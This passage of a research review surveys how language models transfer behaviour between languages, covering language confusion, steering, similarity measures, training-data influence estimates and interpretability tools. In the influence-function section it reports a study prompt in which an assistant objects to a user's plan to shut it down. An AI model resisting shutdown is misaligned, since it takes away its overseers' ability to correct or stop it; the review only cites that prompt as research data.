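Meta's instruction-tuned model Llama 3 8B often understands a request in another language but answers it in English. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested it on requests in 15 languages. An answer passed if every line was in the language of the request. On average, 36.5% of answers passed, with pass rates of 73% in Spanish, 28% in Russian and 8% in Hindi. A version with multilingual instruction tuning passed 96.8% of the time.

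The researchers found the point where each answer first switched to the wrong language and replaced the single token there with the one the multilingual version would have produced. The average pass rate rose to 68.9%, closing about half the gap to the multilingual version. Russian rose from 28% to 78.6%, and Hindi from 8% to 37%. In many cases, then, the model could keep to the right language once that token was corrected.

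Nie and colleagues also used the tuned lens to compare answers that slipped into English with answers that stayed in the target language, in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both groups, but target-language tokens became dominant in the last few layers only in the successful answers.

To find the neurons responsible, they scored each one by how much it raised the probability of the next token w:

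importance = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x),

where x is the residual stream without the neuron's output and v is that output. The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers, and most of them mattered much less in the multilingual version. The score has a built-in preference for late neurons, however. It counts only a neuron's direct effect on the next token, so an early neuron that sets the output language by influencing later layers would score low. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers had changed the language of the answer by acting on features in the first few layers.

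Editing 100 of the neurons reduced wrong-language answers in most languages about as much as multilingual tuning did, without harming the model's general ability. This shows that the late neurons help determine the language. The researchers chose the neurons by comparing Llama 3 with its multilingual version, so the method relied on a model that already had the desired behaviour.

If a small number of late neurons can switch a model's output between English and the user's language, that might explain why a few hundred examples in a second language largely restored the right output language in the tuning experiments. Nobody appears to have checked whether those examples change these neurons.

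### Weaker reasoning in low-resource languages

A model that reasons in writing before it answers usually reasons in English, whatever the language of the question. According to *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), its weaker results in low-resource languages come mainly from misunderstanding the question. The researchers trained detectors to recognise these misunderstandings. When a detector found one, they inserted an English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, translating about 20% of the questions worked nearly as well as translating all of them. The model could usually do the reasoning once it had the question in English.

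In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had models reason in the language of the question instead. They suspected that the same problem activates useful features less strongly in Korean or Thai than in English. For each pair of languages, they took problems the model solved in English but failed in the other language. Using a sparse autoencoder, they listed the features that were strongest at some token in the English solutions but never strongest at any token in the failed ones. They then dropped the most frequent half, which tended to reflect general writing habits, and the rarest tenth.

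In Gemma-2-9B, 28 features remained for English and Korean. All but three, which responded to "of", "the" and "to", were active in both languages. One feature responded to words for needing something, with a peak activation of 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean. Weak activation of a shared feature would limit transfer. If English tuning changed what this feature adds to the residual stream, the change would have only 44% as much effect in Korean at these peaks.

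To test whether stronger activation helps, the researchers added

α Σ_f w_f d_f

to the residual stream at every step of the written solution. Here d_f is the direction of feature f, w_f is its average activation in correct English solutions minus its average in correct solutions in the other language, and α sets the strength. On 311 competition problems, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 52.4% in Korean, from 48.2% to 51.8% in Vietnamese and from 48.2% to 49.2% in Thai. Across the main settings for Gemma, steering recovered an average of 25% to 33% of the gap to English or Spanish.

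These gains are small, and the one in Thai amounts to three more problems solved. In Vietnamese, steering with randomly chosen features did slightly better than steering with the selected ones, at 52.3%, though random features lowered accuracy in Thai and Korean. Suppressing the selected features in English gave clearer results for two of the three sets. English accuracy fell from 56.9% to 50.2% with the set chosen for Korean and to 52.1% with the set for Vietnamese, compared with about 55% with random features. The set for Thai lowered accuracy barely more than random features did.

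Weak activation can't be the whole explanation either. On easier word problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.2% in English and 15.2% in Swahili, and steering raised the Swahili score only to 19.6%. If the model hardly understands Swahili, strengthening its arithmetic features will not help it understand the problem.

### Comparing successes and failures within a language

All this suggests that English training should help a language more when the model's internal representations of that language are closer to its representations of English. For toxicity, sentence retrieval predicted which languages benefited most, but those languages also differed from the rest in other ways, such as how much pretraining text they had.

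Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, avoided this by comparing questions within one language. They introduced a score called DALI, the Discriminative Alignment Index, for multiple-choice questions that exist in English and in translation. Let E_i be the model's vector at some layer for the English text followed by answer option i, and F_i the vector for the French version of the same combination. With S for cosine similarity,

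DALI = 1 if S(E_i, F_i) > S(E_i, F_j) for all i ≠ j, and 0 otherwise.

Each option must be closer to its own translation than to the translation of a different option. A stricter version also requires S(E_i, F_i) to exceed S(E_i, E_j) and S(F_i, F_j), the similarities between different options in the same language.

Suppose a story has two possible endings, each written in English and in another language. Across the two languages, the similarities are 0.84 and 0.82 for the same ending and 0.79 and 0.78 for different endings. DALI is 1 because the matching pairs are more similar. If the two English versions have a similarity of 0.91, the strict score is 0, because different endings in English are more similar than the same ending in two languages. At one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of Hindi story questions scored 1 on DALI, but only 64.9% did on the strict version.

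The researchers counted a transfer as a success if the model was right in both languages, and as a failure if it was right only in English. They did not train the models, so "transfer" here means agreement with the English answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, they made 33 comparisons by applying three measures, both versions of DALI and one other, to 11 combinations of language and test. Successes were better aligned with English than failures in 30 of the 33, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The comparisons also overlap, because all three measures used the same questions. Alignment is therefore linked to transfer, but it only weakly predicts whether the model will get a particular question right.

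To test causation, they took questions that the model answered correctly only in English and copied activations from the English run into the run in the other language. On 148 Italian reading-comprehension questions, copying the vector for the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers. Part of this effect could come from the vector carrying the letter of the right answer, so they also copied vectors from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. For 41.2% of the Italian questions, only the vector from the matching English question corrected the answer.

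By layer 14, then, the English run often had information about the question that the later layers could use and the Italian run lacked. It is harder to say whether the lack of similarity caused the mistake. The English vector may already contain much of the solution, and vectors from successful and failed runs would probably differ whatever had gone wrong earlier.

Copying English activations does not help every model. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced the name with its equivalent in another language, and checked whether the model's predictions stayed the same. Copying the activity of selected neurons from the all-English sentence made predictions more consistent in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, but not in one with 8 billion. In the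 larger model, consistency recovered in the middle layers but dropped again in the last one. Ai and colleagues suggest that similar representations may be necessary for consistent answers but are not sufficient.

### Similarity and English tuning in 21 models

Whether similarity predicts transfer also depends on how researchers measure it. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tuned 21 base models on English data for five tasks and tested them in up to nine other languages. They then compared four measures of similarity with each model's transfer score, its average accuracy in those languages. The last column shows whether the link was still significant when they compared only models from the same family:

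| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with transfer score | Within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close in another | 0.14 | No |
| GMM dominance | How often a token fits another language's typical activations better than its own | 0.52 | No |
| ANC | Whether each neuron responds alike to a sentence and its translation | 0.84 | No |
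| ILO | How far tokens have tokens from other languages among their five nearest neighbours | 0.90 | Yes |

The researchers trace much of the disagreement to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in roughly the same direction. In these models, even two random vectors often had a cosine similarity above 0.9, so a measure that relies on overall geometry can show high similarity everywhere.

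Another problem with GMM dominance is that it first reduces the vectors to the directions in which they vary most. In the models with high scores, two directions accounted for 98% of the variation at the layer with the most apparent sharing. A simple classifier couldn't identify the language from those two directions, but it was right 96% to 99% of the time using the rest. The measure missed the differences between languages because it had discarded the directions that encoded them. XGLM, a family of multilingual models whose variation is spread over thousands of directions, also scored very low, even though those models transferred well.

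The correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence that similarity predicts transfer than it looks, because the transfer score is accuracy after tuning, without subtracting what the model could do before. A model pretrained on more text in the nine languages would probably have a higher score and more mixing between languages, even if neither caused the other. Leaving out OPT, a family of models trained almost entirely on English, reduced the correlation to 0.78. But ILO was also positively correlated with the transfer score across languages within 20 of the 21 individual models. All ten languages in the study are fairly well resourced, so it is unknown whether the measure would work for a language such as Swahili, where a prediction would be most useful.

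### Exchanging features between languages

If a model uses a feature in the same way in two languages, moving the feature's value from one language to the other should not disturb the model. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using five models that solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only problems that a model had solved in all six languages.

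They trained two sparse autoencoders at each layer they studied. One learned only to rebuild the activations. The other had an extra incentive to use similar features for the same problem in every language. For an activation i, the extra term was

−log [ Σ_{j ∈ P(i)} exp(s_ij) / Σ_{k ≠ i} exp(s_ik) ],

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the features of activations i and j, divided by a constant, and P(i) contains the other activations from the same problem. The term gets smaller as activations from the same problem become more similar than activations from different ones.

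The researchers then took a solution in one language, found the features that were also active in another language's solution to the same problem, and replaced their values with those from the other language. They measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next token, using a standard quantity called KL divergence. The disruption per feature was

(KL between languages − KL within a language) / number of features exchanged.

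If exchanging 50 features between French and German gives a divergence of 0.6, and a control exchange within one language gives 0.1, the disruption is 0.01 per feature. Lower values mean that the features are more interchangeable. The table shows how the second autoencoder compared with the first, using CKA to measure similarity:

| Model | Active features shared, first autoencoder | Average rise in similarity with the second | Layers where exchanges became less disruptive |
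|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Similarity rose at nearly every layer, but the features consistently became more interchangeable only in the Qwen models. Llama had the largest rise in similarity, yet its features became more interchangeable at fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, they became less interchangeable at every layer with the second autoencoder. With the first, about 90% of Gemma's active features were active in both languages, but exchanging their values still changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Two languages can evidently activate the same features but require them at different strengths.

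This is a clear warning against using a similarity score as a stand-in for shared function, but it is less damaging to the idea that similar languages transfer better. Both autoencoders described the same model, so the rise in similarity came from the tool and not from any change in how the model handled the languages. Bogdanov and Huang also did not train the models in one language and test them in another. Many of the most consistently shared features signalled that the answer was coming, such as punctuation at the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the result, and may reveal little about the arithmetic itself.

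### Steering directions in other languages

Languages in which safety training took hold largely share the internal signal for refusing, while models recognise harmful requests less clearly in some low-resource languages, as Ivanova (2026) reports in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*

Steering directions for a model's use of software tools also carry over unevenly. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) estimated directions linked to unsafe tool calls in one language and applied them in four others. On average, the directions kept their full effect in Qwen3.5-9B and about half of it in Llama-3.1-8B. A direction estimated from five languages together also worked in Arabic, which was not one of the five.

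Within a model, similarity helped to predict transfer. Portuguese and Spanish had the most similar directions and the strongest transfer, while English and Hindi had the least similar directions and the weakest. The relationship did not hold between models. Ministral-3-8B had the most similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but the smallest effects, partly because the researchers could steer it only gently without harming its ordinary use of tools. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, but the effect of steering also depends on how strongly the model responds to it.

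## What in the training data produces cross-language behaviour

Languages already share neurons and attention heads in base models, although pretraining does not explicitly reward sharing and nearly every document is in a single language. To find out how the sharing arises, researchers have examined models saved at different points in pretraining, removed some of the training text, and estimated how much individual texts contribute to a model's answer. In one case, Anthropic traced a strange cross-language behaviour to faulty training examples.

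### From separate neurons to shared ones

The developers of BLOOM published versions of the model saved during pretraining. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) searched these versions for neurons that respond to particular concepts, such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each of 200 concepts, they collected English sentences that contained it and sentences that did not, and machine-translated both groups into BLOOM's other languages. They ranked the neurons by how reliably their activity separated the two groups, then compared the top 500 for each concept across languages.

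In the version of BLOOM with 560 million weights, the overlap grew during pretraining until two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons on average, far more than chance would produce. The overlap was largest in the middle layers. Translated sentences often keep the same names and numbers, which may account for some of the overlap but can't easily explain its growth, because the sentences didn't change during pretraining.

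The researchers also fixed the 500 neurons for a concept at their typical activity and let the model write without a prompt. With neurons chosen from Spanish sentences about earthquakes, the model saved after 10,000 training steps wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about earthquakes, but in English. Across all the concepts, most of the text produced with neurons chosen from Spanish sentences shifted from Spanish to other languages, mainly English. The neurons seem to have represented both the concept and the language at first, and later mostly the concept.

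Riemenschneider and Frank explain this by compression. A model has a limited number of weights, and storing the same concept separately for "house", "casa" and "Haus" wastes them. Suppose, for illustration, that a concept takes 100 weights and each word for it takes 10. Three separate copies need 330 weights, while one shared concept with three words needs 130. The model can use the 200 it saves to predict something else, so training should favour sharing once weights run short.

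The order of events fits this argument, but a direct test would be to train models of different sizes on the same text. In the simplest version of the argument, larger models should share less between languages because they have more space. Anthropic found the opposite when it compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model, although the larger model may also have been trained on more text. Sharing could also help regardless of space, because text in every language improves a shared concept, while only Swahili text improves a Swahili-only copy.

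In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on nine languages, with English making up half the text, and saved it every 185 million tokens. They tested the saved versions on translating single words. Early in training, the model mostly copied words from the prompt. When asked for the French for "irrtümlich" (German for "mistaken"), it wrote "irréparable", which begins with the same token. After about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that had no tokens in common with their translations.

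To find out when the middle layers became useful, the researchers combined middle layers from earlier versions of the model with the first and last layers of the final one. With middle layers saved after 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the hybrid was 90% as accurate as the final model. By then, the model had largely built its shared machinery, although its own translations did not yet reflect this. The final model was right only 32% of the time, so the experiment covers an early stage of learning.

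### Foreign text in English corpora

Models trained on supposedly English text can often handle other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, attribute this partly to text in other languages in the training data. They ran a language classifier over six widely used English collections and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. This was less than 1% of the text, but it included whole passages in other languages and some sentences next to their translations.

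The amount of stray text in a language helped predict how well a model handled that language. For two versions of RoBERTa, an older Meta model, the amount correlated at 0.59 and 0.67 with accuracy at identifying parts of speech. For T5, a Google model, the correlation was only 0.13, partly because T5 could not represent some scripts. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain the models on purely English text, and they doubted that anyone could filter a large web collection well enough to do so.

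Stray text explains how a model learns some German, but not why it connects German with English. Translated documents could connect them, because they show the same meaning in both languages. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* by removing them from the training data. They trained models with 1.35 billion weights on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the documents mixed English with the other language. Of these, 14% contained translations and 72% mixed the languages without translating, as in forum discussions. The remaining 14% combined unrelated text, such as an English article with a French notice about software.

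For each language pair, the researchers trained one model on everything, one without mixed documents, and two with only one kind put back. The table shows translation quality as BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the percentage of exactly correct answers on two question-answering tests that combine languages:

| Training text | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD | MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|
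| Everything | 22.3 | 30.4% | 21.7% |
| No mixed documents | 9.8 | 27.5% | 23.2% |
| Only translations put back | 20.2 | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Only other mixed text put back | 12.4 | 29.5% | 19.7% |

Removing the mixed documents cut translation quality by more than half, and putting the translations back recovered most of the loss. Question answering changed much less. Scores fell by about a tenth on XQuAD, which requires an answer in a different language from the passage, and rose slightly on MLQA.

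Scores on tests of reasoning and understanding also stayed about the same, but some of these results are weak evidence because the models scored close to chance. In German, for example, they were right about 52% of the time when judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, and guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The models' activations provide better evidence. When Shao and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of 24 to match sentences with their translations, they found the right match 93.7% of the time in models trained on everything and 92.5% in models trained without mixed-language documents. Removing those documents lowered the accuracy for single words more, from 68.7% to 55.1%. Models can therefore learn to represent a sentence and its translation similarly with hardly any translated text, though they match individual words less precisely. The filter targeted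 substantial mixing, so some documents with a few foreign words probably remained.

The model trained without mixed documents also often failed to switch languages. When asked to translate from English into German, it wrote German 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Answering a German request in German requires no switch, so this failure may matter less for instruction following. Shao and colleagues did not instruction-tune their models, so the experiment doesn't show whether translated documents help a model tuned in English follow instructions in German.

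### Estimating the influence of one training text

Removing text shows what a whole category contributes, but every test requires training another model. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, instead estimate how a trained model would change if one text had counted slightly more in training. Let θ be the model's weights, L(z, θ) its prediction error on a training text z, and f(θ) the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. The influence of z on f is

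I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The vector −∇L(z, θ) gives the direction in which training on z would move the weights, and ∇f(θ) shows how f responds to a change in each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, which measures how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

Suppose a model has two weights, training on z pushes them up by 1 and 3, and f rises at rates of 2 and 1 as they increase. If H has 1 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the influence is (2 × 1)/1 + (1 × 3)/10 = 2.3. The second weight contributes only 0.3 despite the stronger push, because changing it would raise the loss on the other data more steeply. Dividing the influence by the number of training texts gives the estimated effect on f of adding one more copy of z.

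H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model with billions of weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it for four Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They considered only the MLP weights and searched only part of the pretraining text.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) measures how much English training texts influence a model's answers in other languages. It uses two English prompts and their answers, including one in which an assistant objects to a user's plan to shut it down. For each model, it finds the ten English training texts with the most influence on each answer, then measures the influence of the same texts on Korean and Turkish translations of the prompts and answers. In the smallest model, the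 English texts had almost no influence on the translated answers, but this influence grew steadily with model size.

For the shutdown prompt, the smallest model's most influential texts shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. Such texts could hardly affect an answer in Korean. In the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave its computer behind, a theme that is the same in any language. Influence between languages therefore seems to grow as part of a wider shift from matching words to matching meanings. As in the comparison of the two Claude models, sharing increases with size, which a simple shortage of space would not predict. However, this result rests on only two prompts.

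Grosse and colleagues also found that no single text accounted for much of an answer. In the largest model, adding another copy of a text rarely raised an answer's log-probability by more than 0.1, which is about a 10% increase in its probability. The model had evidently learned these answers from many texts together. The method describes only small changes around the finished model, so the researchers expect it to miss events such as the formation of a circuit. Their analysis covered pretraining but not instruction tuning.

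More recent work breaks this kind of influence down into parts. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, estimated how a training step on one token u changes the log-probability of another token o in a different context:

change ≈ η (g_o · g_u)(h_o · h_u) + η (Wᵀg_o · Wᵀg_u)(Σ_ℓ h_ℓ,o · h_ℓ,u + k).

Here η is the step size, and g lists the prediction errors for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors h are activations, taken after the last layer in the first term and summed over the earlier layers ℓ in the second. W contains the stored token vectors, and k is the number of tokens the two contexts share.

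The first term is large only if the two predictions involve the same tokens, which is rare for English and Korean. The second term also lets different tokens affect each other if their stored vectors are similar, as those for "house" and "Haus" might be. Both terms also grow with the similarity of the activations, as in the simpler calculation for one weight matrix.

Ren and colleagues tested the formula by using it to match English questions with their translations into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. With the first term alone, it found the right match for 44.5% of mathematics problems and 48.8% of exam questions. With both terms, it found 60.0% and 62.5%. An established influence method did better on the exam questions, at 69.4%, but much worse on the mathematics, at 37.0%. The gain from adding the second term suggests that it captures a real connection between languages, but matching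 a question to its translation doesn't prove that training on one improves the answer to the other.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that methods based on different principles agree only partly about which training texts matter, so the choice of method also affects the results. Researchers can check these estimates by retraining models, but this takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, reports that such a check took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

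### Turning activations into text

In one case, researchers traced an unusual behaviour to its cause by looking at the model's activations first and the data afterwards. They used a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

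‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

A score of 0 means the rebuilt activations are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means they match the originals exactly. The autoencoders for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Before this training, the researchers trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model. Without this step, the descriptions could turn into gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode.

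The training of natural language autoencoders does not directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions they produce often contain invented details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text, though their general themes are more reliable. Anthropic says in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that it reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm the findings by other means.

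### English questions with Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a large Anthropic model, sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. An obvious guess is that the word "vodka" triggered the switch.

The autoencoder's descriptions suggested a different explanation. At tokens before "vodka", they repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" was not necessary for the switch.

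The researchers next examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often each language appeared in the descriptions. The language of the coming answer appeared regularly, well before the model began to write in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. This makes it unlikely that the language names in the autoencoder's output were random. Because the model switched languages in all five conversations, the count doesn't show how often similar descriptions appear when it goes on to answer in English.

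The early signs of a foreign language suggested a cause in the training data. If someone had translated Russian prompts into English but left the responses in Russian, the model would have learned to answer some English prompts in Russian. To predict which ones, it would have had to detect traces of Russian in the translated English, and it might then detect such traces in ordinary users' messages too. The researchers looked for training examples of this kind and found them.

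The faulty pairs are a persuasive explanation because they fit both the behaviour and the activations. Retraining the model without them and checking whether the switching stops would be a stronger test. The autoencoder indicated what to look for, and the evidence for the cause came from the data.

The case was tractable partly because the behaviour was an anomaly, so researchers could compare it with the normal case, in which an English message gets an English answer. It also had a specific cause that was recognisable in the data, namely prompts in one language paired with responses in another. Once researchers suspected such pairs, they could search for them.

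### Tracing ordinary transfer to its causes

When a model tuned in English answers a German request properly, the behaviour probably depends on both stages of training and on a great many texts, each with a small effect. Because the behaviour is correct, researchers cannot explain it by finding a faulty example.

Tracing transfer to the data therefore requires a measure of transfer itself. Let D be the pretraining text and f a score for how well a model answers German requests. The transfer from English tuning is

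T(D) = f(model pretrained on D and tuned in English) − f(model pretrained on D).

The contribution of a group of texts S is then T(D) − T(D without S). Grosse and colleagues' influence functions instead estimate how a text affects a pretrained model's answers. For example, a German encyclopedia might improve the base model's German without making tuning in English any more effective in German. The researchers describe extending their method to cover both pretraining and later training as an important next step.

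*Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence for any behaviour that researchers can express as a smooth function of the weights, not only for the error on a single text. For German requests, the function could be the log-probability of a good answer minus the log-probability of another request, which a base model often writes instead of an answer.

A first experiment on translated text would take fairly little compute, because Shao and colleagues have released their 12 models, each of which took about 6,100 GPU-hours to pretrain. Someone could tune them all to follow instructions in English and test them in French, German or Spanish. If the models pretrained without mixed documents gained as much as the others, instruction following could transfer without translated text. These models are small, though, and might follow instructions poorly in any language.

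Another candidate is German text that pairs questions with answers, such as forum pages. On the elicitation account, a base model could learn to respond to German requests from such text. Testing this would require pretraining new models without those pages. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because German textbooks might have taught the model the same thing. In that case, the effect would appear only after researchers removed both.

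## What the gaps show about the limits of interpretability

Cross-lingual transfer is a useful test of interpretability because researchers have measured it many times, speakers of a language can check the results, and it comes from ordinary training rather than a fault in the data. Existing tools don't fully explain it because they capture only part of a model's computation, their findings may not hold across models, and several explanations can fit the same evidence. Most of these tools also describe a finished model, whereas Leike wanted to know why training had produced that model rather than another.

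### How much of the computation the tools capture

In 2025 Anthropic said its circuit-tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation in Claude, even for short, simple prompts. It took a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each attribution graph also covers only one output token, so InstructGPT's story about the frog would need a separate graph for every token. Natural language autoencoders avoid much of the manual work, but they leave 20% to 40% of the variation in Claude's activations unexplained.

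Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they cannot show why a head attends to one token and not another. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method that can. How strongly a head at token d attends to an earlier token s depends on the score

x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s),

where x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix that belongs to the head. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, with strengths σ_k. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the researchers can calculate how much each earlier part of the model contributed along each direction. They remove the most important contributions one at a time until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. They call the removed contributions signals, and repeat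 the procedure to find what produced them.

Franco and colleagues applied this to the task of naming the person who receives something, which Zhang and colleagues had studied in English and Chinese. In Gemma-2 2B, the average graph had 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if a language model acting as judge matched its description significantly more often to texts that activate the signal than to random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. Franco and colleagues say the test is meant to separate signals from noise, not to measure how good the descriptions are.

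Cammarata gives a much more favourable estimate in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. He looked at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. When he worked on OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically, the team found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact figure depends on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one job.

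Knowing what each neuron responds to only partly explains an answer, because many neurons contribute to every token. In a companion paper, Goodfire tested how many neurons a model needs. It used a version of Qwen that selects 4,096 neurons per layer for each token, in addition to some that are always available. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%.

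inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has roughly 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token. An explanation of one prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron has a clear label.

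The connections between labelled parts can also mislead. A connection's strength depends on how well one feature's output vector lines up with another's input vector. A residual stream with 4,000 entries has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another. If a model has 100,000 features, many of their vectors must overlap, so unrelated features end up connected. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text.

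Someone studying how tuning a model in English affects its German could mistake an unrelated connection inside the model for a link between the languages. Turner and colleagues try to tell the two apart by measuring how much each connection changes the model's output and whether that change improves its predictions. So far they have done this in a one-layer transformer.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote in response to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata's figure covers what neurons respond to, while Hilton's covers everything the model does with them. To explain cross-lingual transfer, researchers need to understand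 a good deal of what the model does with its neurons.

### Whether a finding extends to other models

Most cross-language experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and many of the tasks called for a one-word answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot know whether Goodfire's techniques work on commercial models with undisclosed designs, although some of the work will probably carry over. The same uncertainty applies to most findings about shared features.

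In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. Parts of the two models might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, form at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A finding can extend to a new model in one of these respects but not in another.

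The best-supported finding about languages is that models share the most between them in their middle layers, which holds in several quite different models. There is much less evidence about how the shared parts connect, because few researchers have traced the connections in more than one or two models.

Trott tested the idea on attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding token. If A_h(i, i−1) is the share of its attention that head h at token i gives to the token before, the head's score on a text of n tokens is

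R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i−1).

The test used four sizes of Pythia, a family of English models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine versions of each size that had different random starting weights. A head that always looks one token back scores 1. Strong heads of this kind generally appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. The layer where the heads appeared varied more, especially between models of different sizes.

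If parts that serve several languages behave in the same way, researchers could predict roughly when they will form in a new model but would still have to search for them there. It is far from certain that they do. The Pythia models trained on the same text, and attending to the previous token is useful for almost any text. BLOOM and GPT-3 differ in data, size and vocabulary, and nobody has defined a part that handles requests as precisely as a head that attends to the previous token. Trott also cautions that a head's attention pattern alone doesn't establish its function.

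A circuit found on one prompt may not extend to a different prompt in the same model. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuit for naming the recipient depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia's depended on smaller changes in wording. In a comparison of four languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The circuits were also more alike in related languages.

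This qualifies the earlier finding that mostly the same attention heads matter for the task in English and Chinese. A head can serve both languages while responding to a different signal in each. If English tuning strengthens a signal that German text doesn't produce, the shared head will not carry the change over to German. Some signals carry over between languages, as Boguraev and colleagues showed for grammar. To predict transfer, researchers therefore need to know not only which heads the languages share, but also which signals they share and which ones tuning changes.

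### When several explanations fit

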